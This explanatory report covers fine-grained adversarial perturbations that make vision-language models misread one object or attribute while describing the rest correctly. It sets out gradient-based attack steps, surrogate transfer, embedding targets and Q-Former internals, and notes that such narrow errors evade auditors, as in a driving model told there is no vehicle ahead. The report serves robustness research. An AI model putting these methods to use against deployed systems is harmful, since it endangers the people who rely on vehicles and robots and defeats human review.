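# Fine-grained adversarial manipulation of images in vision-language models: changing one object or attribute and preserving the rest

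## What does it mean to change one object and leave the rest of the image alone?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and a text, usually a question, and produces text in response. An adversarial attack on a VLM causes it to misinterpret an image by adding a pattern of noise so faint that a person notices little or nothing. Most of these attacks are designed either to degrade the answer or to make the model interpret the whole image as something else. A fine-grained attack is designed to make the model misidentify one object, or one attribute of one object, while still describing everything else correctly.

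In *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) used a photograph of a brown house and a boy in a snowsuit. They computed noise meant to make the model identify the house as red while people still see it as brown. Before the attack, the image vector that best matched the word "red" had a similarity of 0.18 to it, where 1 is a perfect match. Afterwards, the highest similarity to "red" was about 0.36, while the figure for "snowsuit" stayed roughly the same. Attention maps, which show the parts of the image that contribute to a given vector, placed "red" on the house and "snowsuit" on the boy's clothes.

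For this photograph they report similarities and maps, but no answers from a model. For another, of a person with an umbrella on a wet street, they quote GPT-4's answers. When asked about the person's coat, GPT-4 said it was blue, the false colour the attackers had chosen. When asked where the person was, it correctly described a cobblestone street in the rain. One extra question is weak evidence that everything else was preserved, but the example illustrates the attacker's goal of changing one detail while the model still describes the rest correctly.

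### From pixels to an answer

A VLM first processes the image with an encoder, usually a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into small squares called patches and turns each one into a vector. Many open VLMs reuse CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI trained on images paired with captions. One common version divides a 336 × 336 pixel image into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, which makes 24 × 24 = 576 patches.

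In every layer, an operation called attention adds to each patch vector a weighted mixture of the others, so by the last layer the vector for a piece of brown wall also contains some information about the sky and the boy. The final patch vectors are called patch features. The encoder also has an extra vector, [CLS], which belongs to no square and summarizes the whole image. This summary is the global embedding, which CLIP compares with a caption's vector to determine whether the picture and text match.

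A language model cannot use these vectors directly, so a projector converts them into the kind of vectors the model uses to represent words. In LLaVA, a widely studied open VLM, the projector is a simple mapping applied to each patch feature. In BLIP-2, it is the Q-Former, in which 32 learned queries each gather information from the image. Qwen3-VL, a newer model, merges every 2 × 2 block of neighbouring patches into one vector (Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar, 2026, *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*). It passes the image to the language model as four parallel sequences of these vectors.

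The language model then generates its answer from the projected vectors and the question. It has no other access to the picture, so an attacker who can shift those vectors does not need to alter the language model or the question.

### A change too small to notice

Write $x$ for the clean image and $\delta$ for the noise. The attacked image is $x' = x + \delta$, and the attacker accepts a limit

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon .$$

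The L-infinity norm on the left is the largest change to any single pixel value, and ε is the perturbation budget. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so with a budget of 8/255 a value of 120 may end up anywhere between 112 and 128. The budget doesn't limit how many values change, so all 338,688 values in a 336 by 336 colour image may change at once. Other norms measure the size of a change differently. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, a survey by Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), notes that an L0 limit leads to changes in a few elements instead of small changes to many.

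Attacks on VLMs typically limit the change to each pixel value to 8/255 or 16/255, but a smaller limit can be enough with full access to the model. At 4/255, or 1.6% of the intensity range, Zhang and colleagues completely replaced the main object of a scene in 38.2% of their image pairs. A replacement counted as complete if the model's output named the new object, confirmed that it was present and denied that the old one was. At 2/255, the share was 8.7%. At 1/255, the smallest limit they tried, each value can only go up by one, go down by one or stay the same.

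A perturbation budget is a proxy for invisibility, but it doesn't guarantee it. *V-Attack* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared several attacks under the same budget and found that two of them left obvious traces, including an elephant whose skin had taken on a giraffe-like texture.

To find the noise, the attacker writes down a loss $L$, a number that falls as the model's reading approaches the desired one. The gradient of $L$ gives, for every pixel value, the direction in which the loss rises. The standard method takes many small steps the other way:

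$$x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big(x_k - \eta \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_k))\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. If a value differs from the clean image by more than the budget, Clip moves it back to the edge of the budget. Clip also keeps every value within the valid pixel range.

Suppose a pixel value is 120, the budget is 8, the step size is 1 and the gradient is +0.003. Raising the value would raise the loss, so the step lowers it to 119. The step depends only on the gradient's sign, not its size. If the sign stays positive, the value reaches 112 after eight steps and clipping keeps it there. If the sign flips after four steps because other pixels have changed, the value rises again from 116. Cao and colleagues ran 200 such steps (in a variant with momentum) under a budget of 8, so most of the computation went into determining which values to raise and which to lower.

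The loss determines whether this procedure makes a broad change, such as turning a street into a fruit bowl, or a narrow one, such as turning a brown house red.

### What the attacker has access to

How an attacker gets the gradient depends on their access to the model, which a survey by Jain and colleagues divides into three levels. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole model, including its architecture, parameters and gradients. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has part of it, very often the image encoder. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. The gray-box case is realistic because developers often put a public encoder into an otherwise private system. *ADVEDM* (2025), a study of attacks on VLMs that steer cars and robot arms, assumes that the encoder is public and that the operator has fine-tuned the language model on private data.

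An attacker without gradients from the target model can query it many times and learn from the answers. The alternative is transfer, in which the attacker computes the noise on a surrogate model whose gradients are available and then tries it on the target. Transfer can work because separately trained encoders often respond to similar patterns, and it works better when the surrogate and target share an encoder. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) makes the point that an image prepared against a known open encoder can be used against any system that relies on that encoder.

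*V-Attack* scored higher when the target model used the same encoder as the surrogate. With a single surrogate, the attack scored 0.55 out of 1 on captions from LLaVA, which shares that encoder, and between 0.21 and 0.45 on three models not matched to the surrogate. Computing the noise on several surrogates at once raised the scores on those three models to between 0.54 and 0.67.

Papers use these labels more loosely than the survey defines them. Cao and colleagues call their attack black-box, but for the open models they tested, the surrogate contains the victim's own image encoder, which makes the attack gray-box by the survey's definitions. Their trials on GPT-4 and Gemini are strictly black-box, so success rates from the two settings are not directly comparable.

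### The goal in symbols

*ADVEDM* also supplies the clearest definition of a fine-grained attack. Split the model's text about the clean image into descriptions of its $n$ objects, $D_1, \dots, D_n$, and let $D'_1, \dots, D'_n$ be the descriptions after the attack. With $j$ as the target object, the attacker looks for an image $x'$ that solves

$$\min_{x'} \ \mathrm{Sim}(D'_j, D_j) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{Sim}(D'_i, D_i) > \tau \ \text{ for all } i \ne j, \qquad \|x' - x\| < \epsilon .$$

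Sim measures how close two texts are in meaning. The description of the house should move as far as possible from what it was, each other description should stay above a similarity threshold τ, and the image should stay within the budget. (The original writes the budget with the L2 norm, the ordinary Euclidean length, and then sets it to 8/255. Taken literally, that would let one colour value move by eight levels and nothing else move at all, so the number only makes sense as an L-infinity budget.)

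Any change in how the model reads the target satisfies the formula's requirement for the target. The house example is stricter because the house has to become red. Nie and colleagues also choose the wrong answer in advance in what they call a local semantic attack, for instance requiring that a banana be read as an apple. Their score measures how far the substitution succeeded but does not explicitly measure whether other content was preserved. A high score for changing the target does not show that the rest was preserved, or vice versa.

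A list of objects also captures only roughly what a model can report. In *Replace-then-Perturb*, Jang, Lyu and colleagues (2024) use a photograph of books, alphabet blocks, pencils, a drawing and an apple, and try to make a model identify the apple as a baseball. They then consider questions such as what lies below the baseball. To answer well, the model must place the baseball where the apple is and still identify the surrounding objects correctly. Some other answers should change with the target: if the apple is now a baseball, the picture no longer contains any fruit. A sensible requirement that every other reading stay the same therefore has to exempt whatever follows from the changed object.

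The tension between changing and preserving is older than VLMs. Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, attacked a network that labels every pixel of a street scene as road, car, person and so on. They wanted all pedestrians to vanish from the labelling and all else to remain, so that a human supervisor would see a plausible scene. Instead of a hard threshold they put a weight in the loss, which says how much hiding pedestrians counts against keeping the background. With no special weight, the attack hid 41% of pedestrian pixels and preserved 96% of the background. With almost all the weight on the pedestrians it hid 92% and preserved 86%. (Pedestrians cover few pixels, so an unweighted loss mostly rewards leaving things alone.)

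### Few pixels and little meaning are different things

The noise that hid those pedestrians covered the entire image, but it mainly changed the labels of one class of object. The attack used the same noise pattern for every image, computed before the pedestrians' positions in new scenes were known.

An attack can also change only a small part of the image without limiting which parts of the answer change. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (Ai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts all its noise into a few square regions and leaves the remaining pixels alone. It chooses the regions by blanking out each one in turn and observing how much the model's text changes. The untargeted version counts as successful once the text as a whole differs enough from the original, and no condition protects the description of objects outside the noisy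 squares.

A perturbation can be confined to some pixels without its effect being confined to some meaning, and vice versa, because the encoder mixes information from across the image. Nie and colleagues picked patches at random in CLIP, plotted where each one drew its information from, and found that the sources spread across unrelated regions of the image. Noise on the bricks of the house can therefore affect the vectors for the snowsuit, and noise in the sky can alter how the model represents the house. Metzen and colleagues met the same obstacle in their segmentation network. Each output depends on a wide area of the image and these areas overlap, so an attacker cannot choose the noise for one output without affecting its neighbours.

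An attack can change less of the image's content than the attacker intended. Zhang and colleagues tried to replace everything in a picture of a dog with the content of a picture of a cat, position by position, but the model described a tabby cat lying on the sunlit stone steps from the dog's photograph. They call this semantic fusion, meaning that the language model combines parts of the old scene and the new one into one coherent description.

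An attacker who wants a narrow effect therefore gains little from drawing a box around the object and confining the noise to it. Noise over the whole image may even help, since it gives the attacker room to cancel side effects. In the 2017 experiments, doubling the noise budget from 10 to 20 hid hardly any more pedestrians but preserved 87% of the background instead of 86%. A difference of one percentage point is weak evidence, though, and *ADVEDM* reports the reverse for VLMs, with preservation dropping markedly at budgets of 12/255 and above.

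### Why this is not image editing

If someone edits a photo to turn a brown house red, a model that answers "red" is right, and a person looking at the picture will agree. An adversarial attack aims to make the model answer "red" while a person still sees a brown house.

Jang and colleagues use both techniques in one procedure. A segmentation model first locates the apple, and an image generator paints a baseball in its place. The attacker never shows this visibly edited image to the victim model and uses it only as a target. The attacker extracts the edited image's patch features, then adds faint noise to the original photograph until the photograph's features resemble them. The altered photograph still appears to show an apple, but its features are approximately those of a baseball among books and pencils.

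A local change can still be visible. Ai and colleagues concede that their noisy squares can stand out, but argue that noise over the whole image disturbs more of the picture.

### Why a narrow error can matter more

An attack that garbles the whole scene tends to be easy to notice. *ADVEDM* illustrates this with a VLM that plans a car's next move. Given the clean image, the model describes a green light, a truck ahead and cars to the left, and plans to continue at a safe speed and distance. After a conventional attack, it describes a plate of fruit on a table with a cat nearby, reports no connection to a road, and gives no driving decision. After a fine-grained attack, it still reports the green light correctly, but it reports no vehicle ahead and says the car can accelerate.

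That last output has the form of a normal decision, so a check for malformed answers would not catch it. A human reviewer would also have difficulty catching it. Zhang and colleagues point out that a successful targeted attack produces a coherent alternative, which gives an auditor little sign of manipulation. Follow-up questions can expose a cruder attack, because a model that misreads the whole scene answers them oddly. They are much less useful when every answer but one is true.

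These attacks use digital noise, so the attacker must be able to alter the image file or the data stream between the camera and the model. *ADVEDM* lists this as a limitation and leaves attacks with physical objects to later work.

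## Why do attacks on a whole-image embedding change too much?

Most targeted attacks on VLMs work on the global embedding, the single vector in which the encoder summarizes a picture. The attacker chooses a target and adjusts the noise added to an image until the image's vector points in nearly the same direction as the target's. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

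Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, set out the two versions that later papers still use as baselines. In MF-it, which matches image features to text features, the target is a sentence $t$:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \cos\big(E_I(x+\delta),\, E_T(t)\big)$$

Here $E_I$ and $E_T$ are the surrogate's image and text encoders. In MF-ii, a text-to-image generator $G$ first paints a picture of the sentence, and the attacker matches picture to picture:

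$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \cos\big(E_I(x+\delta),\, E_I(G(t))\big)$$

Neither formula has a term for anything the attacker might want to keep. The clean image matters only as the starting point and through the perturbation budget.

The 2023 experiments had no reason to preserve anything in the original photograph. They paired photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, with random captions from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. In one example, BLIP-2 describes a picture of an avocado-shaped armchair as a pencil drawing of a sports car, and the armchair's absence from the description counts as part of the attack's success.

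The similarities that Zhao and colleagues report also show how far the objective can move an image's embedding toward the target. On one CLIP encoder, the clean photographs scored 0.142 against their unrelated target sentences, and pictures generated from those sentences scored 0.313. MF-ii raised the photographs' score to 0.302, about the same as the generated pictures, and MF-it raised it to 0.570, well above them.

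Xie, Bie and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Attack*, took the same idea further. They blend the embedding of an image with the embedding of its caption into one vector $F$, write a new caption for the attacked image at every step, and push up a quantity built on this difference:

$$\cos(F_{\text{target}}, F_{\text{adv}}) - \beta \cos(F_{\text{clean}}, F_{\text{adv}})$$

The second term raises the score as the attacked image moves away from the clean one. This suits replacing a whole scene, as in one of Xie and colleagues' illustrations, where the caption changes from a bird in a park to two boys playing baseball. A fine-grained attack needs the opposite, because $F_{\text{clean}}$ contains every fact that should survive. Xie and colleagues also have a language model cut the target sentence down to its verbs and objects, so the target describes even less of a scene.

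### Better aim at the same kind of target

Work since 2025 has mostly addressed a different problem, which is that noise computed on one encoder often fails on another. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents M-Attack. Each step takes a random crop covering between half and all of the attacked image, enlarges it to full size, and pulls its embedding toward that of the target picture or a crop of that picture. Matching the two whole images instead gave the highest similarity on the surrogate encoders but the lowest success rate on the victim models. A close match between two global embeddings is therefore poor evidence that the attack will work on another model.

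Li and colleagues also looked at what models wrote when earlier attacks failed. Some answers were vague, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract". Vague answers made up 6% of failures for one attack on GPT-4o and 76% for another on Gemini 2.0, the lowest and highest shares. An attacker who wants to change one detail can't use these answers either, because they lose detail across the whole picture.

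The successor, M-Attack-V2, is "fine-grained" in a different sense from the one in this report. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) use the term for the local detail of the target picture, which they try to plant in the attacked image crop by crop. They do not try to preserve the original's other content. They score the attack by a language model's judgement of how well the answer fits the target and by a count of target keywords in the answer. Neither score measures how much of the original scene remains.

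M-Attack-V2 addresses an instability in the crops. The encoder's patches lie on a fixed grid, so shifting a crop by a few pixels changes the content of every patch and therefore the gradient. Once two crops shared less than 80% of their combined area, the cosine similarity of their gradients fell below 0.1, so successive steps pushed the pixels in almost unrelated directions. M-Attack-V2 averages the gradients of ten crops per step and adds two more images that resemble the target. This raised the similarity between successive gradients from near zero to about 0.2, and the success rate on GPT-6 Astra from 40% to 60%.

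*SGHA-Attack* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single target picture with five generated ones, weighted by how well each fits the target sentence. It matches the encoder's middle layers as well as its last. At those layers it compares the [CLS] vector and the average of all patch vectors. Averaging discards which patch held what, so the comparison is still global. On LLaVA the method produced the target description in 96.4% of cases, compared with 61.0% for MF-ii and 27.6% for MF-it. After the attack, one model described a photograph of three white wolves as a bathroom with tiled walls. The paper also reports a structural similarity of 0.89 between clean and attacked images, but that figure compares pixels and doesn't measure how much of the original description survives.

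Unwanted content is the actual subject of one paper in this line, although it is content that comes from the target. Also in 2026, Huang, Luo and colleagues, in *Text-Guided Gradient Refinement*, point out that a generator asked for a photo of a dog has to pick a breed and a background, and that MF-ii then copies both. They computed the gradient toward the target picture, $g_I$, and the gradient toward the target sentence, $g_T$, for 200 images. The two opposed each other in 15.5% of cases at the first step and in 83.5% at step 299. Where they conflict, the method removes the part of the picture's gradient that works against the sentence:

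$$g_I' = g_I - \frac{g_I \cdot g_T}{\|g_T\|^2}\, g_T$$

It then mixes the two gradients, with a weight of 0.7 on the picture. In one example, the target is a cart full of luggage. M-Attack led the model to describe a sailboat mast with a faint, distorted cityscape over it. The cityscape came from the background of the target picture, and the mast presumably came from the original photograph. After the correction, the model described a blue luggage cart and no longer mentioned the sailboat. This result is better by the paper's standard but worse for a fine-grained attacker, who wants to preserve the rest of the original photograph.

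### The arithmetic on four axes

A toy example shows where the damage comes from. Suppose an embedding has only four directions, all at right angles: the new attribute (the house is red), the old attribute (the house is brown), and two other facts about the picture, B and C. The clean image contains the old attribute and both facts in equal parts. Scaled to length 1, as CLIP's vectors are, it is

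$$c = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{3}}(0, 1, 1, 1).$$

Its similarity with fact B is $1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.58$.

An attacker who aims only at "red" has the target $(1, 0, 0, 0)$. If the attack succeeds completely, the image's vector equals the target and its similarity with B is 0. Because the vector's length is fixed, the other three components must shrink as red grows, and on the shortest path they shrink in equal proportion. The old colour, brown, therefore shrinks no faster than B and C, which the attacker wants to keep. Halfway along the path, red is 0.71, while brown, B and C have each dropped to 0.41.

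Now let the target be the full caption with one word edited, $\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{3}}(1, 0, 1, 1)$. Complete success leaves the similarity with B at 0.58, exactly where it began. The trouble is that the clean image already agrees with this target:

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(0\cdot 1 + 1\cdot 0 + 1\cdot 1 + 1\cdot 1) = \tfrac{2}{3} \approx 0.67$$

The attack can raise the similarity by only 0.33, compared with 1 when the target was "red" alone. The possible gain shrinks further as the number of unchanged facts grows. With nine unchanged facts instead of two, the clean image and the target already have a similarity of 0.90, so the attack can gain only 0.10.

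Partial success is also ambiguous, as the table shows.

| What the image's vector contains | Similarity with fact B | Similarity with the edited caption |
|---|---|---|
| Brown, B and C (clean image) | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Red only | 0 | 0.58 |
| B and C, with no colour | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Red and B, with C lost | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Red, B and C (the goal) | 0.58 | 1 |

In the third row, the attack has erased the brown without making anything red. In the fourth, the house is red, but an unrelated fact has disappeared. Both score 0.82 on the objective, so if an attack stalls there, the attacker can't tell from the score which of these failures occurred.

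In real embeddings, "red" and "brown" are not at right angles as they are in the example, and even a matching picture and sentence scored only about 0.3 in the experiments of 2023. But the example still separates two causes that papers on fine-grained attacks tend to treat as one. Cao and colleagues, for instance, argue that similarity between global embeddings is too coarse for changing one thing. Part of that coarseness comes from reducing a scene to one vector and one score. The rest comes from the choice of target, which an attacker can change without modifying the encoder.

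### How much of the scene survives

The best figures on the damage come from *ADVEDM*, which tested three such attacks on 1,000 MS-COCO images and five open VLMs with a budget of 8/255. The attacks were MF-it, MF-ii and a CLIP-based attack that the paper calls PGD (projected gradient descent, the general name for the step-and-clip procedure). A language model listed the objects in each VLM's description before and after the attack. The semantic preservation rate (SPR) is the share of objects in the first list that also appear in the second.

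| Attack | Attack success rate | Described objects that survive (SPR) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 73.9% | 19.2% |
| MF-it | 83.1% | 14.8% |
| MF-ii | 85.2% | 11.3% |

If a description named ten objects before the attack, it would typically still name one or two of them afterward. Across the models, the share of objects that remained ranged from 22.5% for PGD on LLaVA down to 9.0% for MF-ii on MiniGPT-4. The fine-grained methods that *ADVEDM* proposes kept 66.7% and 71.6% on the same test.

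The success rates in this table deserve some suspicion because they are what one would expect from attacks that remove the target object by destroying the whole scene. *ADVEDM* counts an attack as successful if a chosen object disappears from the description or, in its other task, if a new one appears. MF-ii removes 88.7% of all described objects, so an object picked at random would disappear almost nine times in ten without being targeted. Its measured success rate is 85.2%. The pattern is similar for the other two attacks. MF-it removes 85.2% of objects and succeeds in 83.1% of cases, and PGD removes 80.8% and succeeds in 73.9%. This comparison is rough because the paper gives one success rate per baseline and does not split it by task.

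The same attacks do badly when success requires a usable wrong answer. On 100 road scenes from a driving benchmark, *ADVEDM* counted an attack as successful only if the model produced a valid driving decision that matched the false scene. The three baseline attacks succeeded in 14.8% to 17.3% of cases on average, and in 14.3% to 19.5% on a second set of 100 scenes. A conventional attack also failed on a robot arm told to take a CD off a toy car and put a toy person on a triangle. The model reported an apple and a book on the table, then a fork and a doll after looking further, and aborted the task.

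How much of this is due to the global embedding depends on which targets the baselines used. *ADVEDM* used the official code for MF-it and MF-ii, and its description of the set-up does not mention targets that restate the full scene with one object changed. If the targets were unrelated captions, as in the original experiments, the attacks were designed to lose the original scene.

Cao and colleagues gave their baselines a different kind of target, a false answer to one question about the image. After attacks with MF-it, MF-ii and Chain of Attack, the models still answered 61% to 81% of unrelated questions correctly. The toy example would lead us to expect more damage, since such a target is close to aiming at "red" alone. The contrast with 11% to 19% of objects suggests that the target matters a good deal, but the evidence is weak because answering one question, sometimes with a yes or no,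 is much easier than naming everything in a picture again.

Running MF-it with an edited full caption and MF-ii with an edited full picture, on the same images and with the same measure of preservation, would settle the question. Neither paper describes this experiment. The apple-to-baseball attack of Jang and colleagues used an edited full picture as its target, but it matched patch features instead of the global embedding. The *ADVEDM* figures therefore show how these attacks perform as researchers usually run them, not the best that an attack on a global embedding could achieve.

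### Which object is red?

A full caption would also run into a problem that the four axes don't show. The first axis represents "the house is red" as a single direction in the embedding. If the embedding instead has separate directions for "red" and "house", it also needs a way to record that the two belong together. Researchers call this attribute binding, and CLIP is weak at it.

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that the weakness is geometric. They consider any space of unit vectors where pictures and texts are compared by cosine similarity and basic content is represented correctly. For example, a picture of a cat and a dog must lie closer to "cat" and to "dog" than to any other object. The best position for that picture is the sum of the cat and dog vectors, scaled to length 1, which is also how the toy example builds its images. Because a sum ignores order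 and grouping, a red house with a brown snowsuit and a brown house with a red snowsuit end up at the same point, since they contain the same objects and colors. Kang and colleagues conclude that no space of this kind can represent both basic content and binding.

The proof concerns an idealized CLIP. It assumes, among other things, that the vectors of all the objects sum to roughly zero. Its result need not hold exactly for trained encoders, and experiments suggest that it doesn't.

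Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, first confirmed that CLIP is poor at choosing between captions that differ only in which object has which attribute. They showed it scenes with two objects and had it choose between the correct caption and one with the attributes swapped, such as "blue cube and red sphere" for a red cube and a blue sphere. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. CLIP was right 56% of the time on simple coloured shapes, and 51% and 50% on two sets of animal scenes.

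They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads one property off a fixed vector, to name the colour of a given shape from the image embedding alone, without captions. It picked the right colour out of eight 96% of the time on combinations it had not seen in training. As a control, they trained encoders to recognize attributes without tying them to objects, and a probe on those encoders reached only 66%. This suggests that CLIP's image vector holds the information about which object is which colour, but the comparison with text does not use it.

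This makes MF-it the weaker attack whenever the target is a full scene. An edited caption with a red house and a brown snowsuit scores almost the same as the caption with the colours swapped, so the gradient does little to push the red onto the house. Zhao and colleagues cited this kind of behaviour in 2023 as a reason to prefer picture targets. A picture of the edited scene should better capture which colour belongs to which object, since both sides of the comparison are then image vectors.

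The size of the improvement is uncertain. A probe learns to pick out the few directions that encode the cube's colour, whereas cosine similarity adds up all directions, so a small difference in binding can have little effect on the total. When Koishigarina and colleagues added more objects to their scenes of simple shapes, the probes could still recover the colours, especially from text embeddings. But a busy street, where misreading a single car could matter most, is much more cluttered than those scenes.

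## How does a query-based projector divide an image into separate outputs?

An attack on the global embedding changes a single vector that encodes the whole image. A Q-Former instead passes 32 vectors to the language model, so an attacker might be able to change the few that encode the house and leave the others as they are. How well this can work depends on how the Q-Former distributes the image's content across those vectors.

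Li, Li and colleagues (2023) designed the Q-Former in *BLIP-2* for a different purpose, which was to connect an existing image encoder to an existing language model without the expense of retraining either. The encoder and language model stay frozen, meaning that their parameters never change, and only the Q-Former and a small layer after it are trained.

BLIP-2's encoder divides a 224 × 224 pixel image into a 16 × 16 grid of patches. It produces one vector for each of the 256 patches and a [CLS] vector, 257 in total. In the smaller of the two encoders that Li and colleagues used, each vector has 1,024 numbers. The Q-Former outputs 32 vectors of 768 numbers, so the language model gets 24,576 numbers instead of 263,168, less than a tenth as many. The Q-Former reads all 257 vectors, so it can use local detail that the [CLS] vector lacks. Cao and colleagues are therefore imprecise when they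 describe it as transforming "global image embeddings" into fine-grained outputs.

A learned query is a list of 768 numbers fixed by training, so query 7 starts out the same for a photograph of a house as for a photograph of a street. The queries then pass through a stack of transformer blocks. Self-attention in every block mixes information among the 32 queries, and cross-attention in every second block adds information from the patch features. The final vector for each query, called the query output, differs from image to image.

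### One cross-attention step in numbers

Put the patch features in a matrix $X$, one row per patch, and the queries in a matrix $Q$. Two learned matrices turn each patch feature into a key, which determines how well it matches a query, and a value, which is the content it contributes:

$$K = XW_K, \qquad V = XW_V, \qquad Y = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here $d$ is the length of a key. The softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the sum over all patches, so each query's weights are positive and add up to 1. Each row of $Y$ is a weighted average of the patches' values.

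Suppose there are two queries, A and B, and three patches showing a wall of the house, the boy's snowsuit and the sky. Each key has four numbers, so $\sqrt{d} = 2$. If query A's dot products with the three keys are 4, 0 and 2, its scaled scores are 2, 0 and 1. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 1 and 2.72, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives query A's weights for the three patches.

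| | Wall | Snowsuit | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query A, scaled score | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Query A, weight | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Query B, scaled score | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Query B, weight | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 |

Each patch also has a value made of two numbers, the first for "house" and the second for "clothing". The wall's value is (1, 0), the snowsuit's is (0, 1) and the sky's is (0, 0). Query A's result is then (0.67, 0.09) and query B's is (0.24, 0.67). A's result is mostly about the house and B's is mostly about the clothing, but each includes some information about the other.

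Suppose noise wipes out the wall's value and leaves the weights alone. A loses 0.67 of "house" and B loses 0.24. The change reaches both queries, but it reaches A almost three times as strongly, and a fine-grained attack on query outputs tries to exploit that kind of difference. (Real noise changes the keys too, so the weights also move.)

Self-attention then blurs the division further. If it adds 30% of B's vector to A's, A becomes (0.74, 0.29). Its clothing component more than triples, although A's weights on the patches don't change. The real Q-Former also runs cross-attention in 12 parallel heads, each with its own matrices, so one query can take information from the wall in one head and from the boy in another.

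### What the first training stage rewards

In the first stage, Li and colleagues train the Q-Former on captioned images, without a large language model attached. To process the captions, the Q-Former includes a text transformer that shares its self-attention layers with the queries. They train it on three tasks at once, each with a different mask that determines which vectors may attend to which.

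Image-text contrast trains the Q-Former to tell an image's own caption from the captions of other images in the same batch. The text transformer condenses caption $t$ into one vector $e_t$. The score for an image and a caption is the similarity of the best-matching query output:

$$s(x,t) = \max_{i}\ \cos(q_i, e_t)$$

Queries and text can't attend to each other here, because otherwise the queries could simply pick up the caption.

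In image-text matching, the model predicts whether a caption belongs to an image. Queries and text can attend to each other freely. A small classifier produces a score from each of the 32 query outputs, and the prediction is based on their average. Li and colleagues deliberately include wrong captions that are hard to reject.

For text generation, the Q-Former has to write the caption word by word. The words can attend to the queries and to earlier words but have no direct access to the image, so anything in the caption that depends on the picture has to pass through the queries. This task puts pressure on the 32 outputs to contain, between them, whatever captions mention. It does not specify which output should contain what. (Cao and colleagues later adapted all three tasks into losses for their attack.)

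Only the contrast task clearly favors specialized queries, because it scores a caption by its maximum similarity to any query output. Suppose the vectors for "a brown house" and "a boy in a snowsuit" are at right angles. If one query output matches the first caption exactly and another matches the second, both captions score 1. Two identical outputs halfway between the captions would score only 0.71 on each. If the task used the average instead of the maximum, the identical outputs would still score 0.71, but the specialized ones would score only (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5.

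But training rewards query outputs for separating only if different captions single out different things. BLIP-2 kept two captions per image in its training data and drew one at each step. A caption such as "a boy in a snowsuit in front of a brown house" covers the whole scene, and one query output that matches it earns the full score. The score is the maximum over all 32 outputs, so the other 31 can be anything, including copies of the matching one.

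Taking the maximum also limits which queries the contrast task trains. For each caption, the gradient enters only through the output closest to it, so with two captions, at most two of an image's 32 outputs are pulled toward a correct caption at any point in training. The task acts directly on another output only when that output is the closest to a wrong caption, and then it pushes the output away.

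Similar problems occur in search methods that represent each image by a set of vectors. Kim, Kim and Kwak (2022), in *Improving Cross-Modal Retrieval with Set of Diverse Embeddings*, proposed a new similarity function because the existing ones had side effects. *Maximal Matching Matters* (2025) identifies two problems, sparse supervision and the collapse of a set into near-copies. In its tests, searching with each vector of an earlier method separately returned identical or very similar results. Its remedy includes a loss that pushes the vectors of a set apart. BLIP-2's three training tasks have no such loss, so they would allow the Q-Former's queries to collapse, though this doesn't prove that they do.

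### Fitting the outputs to a language model

The second stage attaches a frozen language model. A linear layer converts each query output to the length of a word vector, and the 32 converted vectors go in front of the text. The language model then generates the caption, or completes it if given the beginning, and the error in its predictions trains the Q-Former and the linear layer. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), which uses BLIP-2 as a template for connecting frozen models, calls the inserted vectors prefix tokens.

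This second stage does not use the maximum over queries. The language model receives all 32 outputs and can combine them in any way, so information about the house may be in one output or spread across ten. Training therefore need not preserve any division of labour among the queries from the first stage. This matters for attacks because Cao and colleagues compute their noise on a Q-Former that has completed only the first stage, while the models they attack have also completed the second.

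InstructBLIP, a later model with the same architecture, also feeds the user's question into the Q-Former, so its query outputs can change with the question even when the image stays the same.

### Does each query stand for an object?

Cao and colleagues write that each query output captures a distinct semantic aspect of the image, citing *BLIP-2*. The method section of *BLIP-2* makes the weaker claim that training forces the queries as a group to extract the visual information most relevant to the text.

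Their own evidence is the pair of attention maps that placed "red" on the house and "snowsuit" on the boy. The maps were sharper when the attack also kept the unrelated queries fixed. But both maps come from one photograph, and each is for the query output, out of 32, that was most similar to its word. They don't show what the other 30 queries attended to, or whether the "snowsuit" query would also attend to the clothes in another picture.

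Results from a larger set of queries are more mixed. In *DeCo*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2024) traced how image patches influenced each of the 64 queries in a Q-Former they had trained themselves. Their method combines attention weights with gradients across layers, which makes it more informative than a single layer's attention. Some queries responded to recognizable things, such as individual zebras, the texture of their coats or the grass behind them, but many repeated each other. In a photograph of remote controls, two almost identical queries drew on the same panel of the same remote, while no query kept the detail that one remote had purple and red buttons.

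This kind of repetition complicates a fine-grained attack. If the outputs of three queries encode a brown house and the attack changes only one of them to encode a red house, the language model still receives two that encode a brown one.

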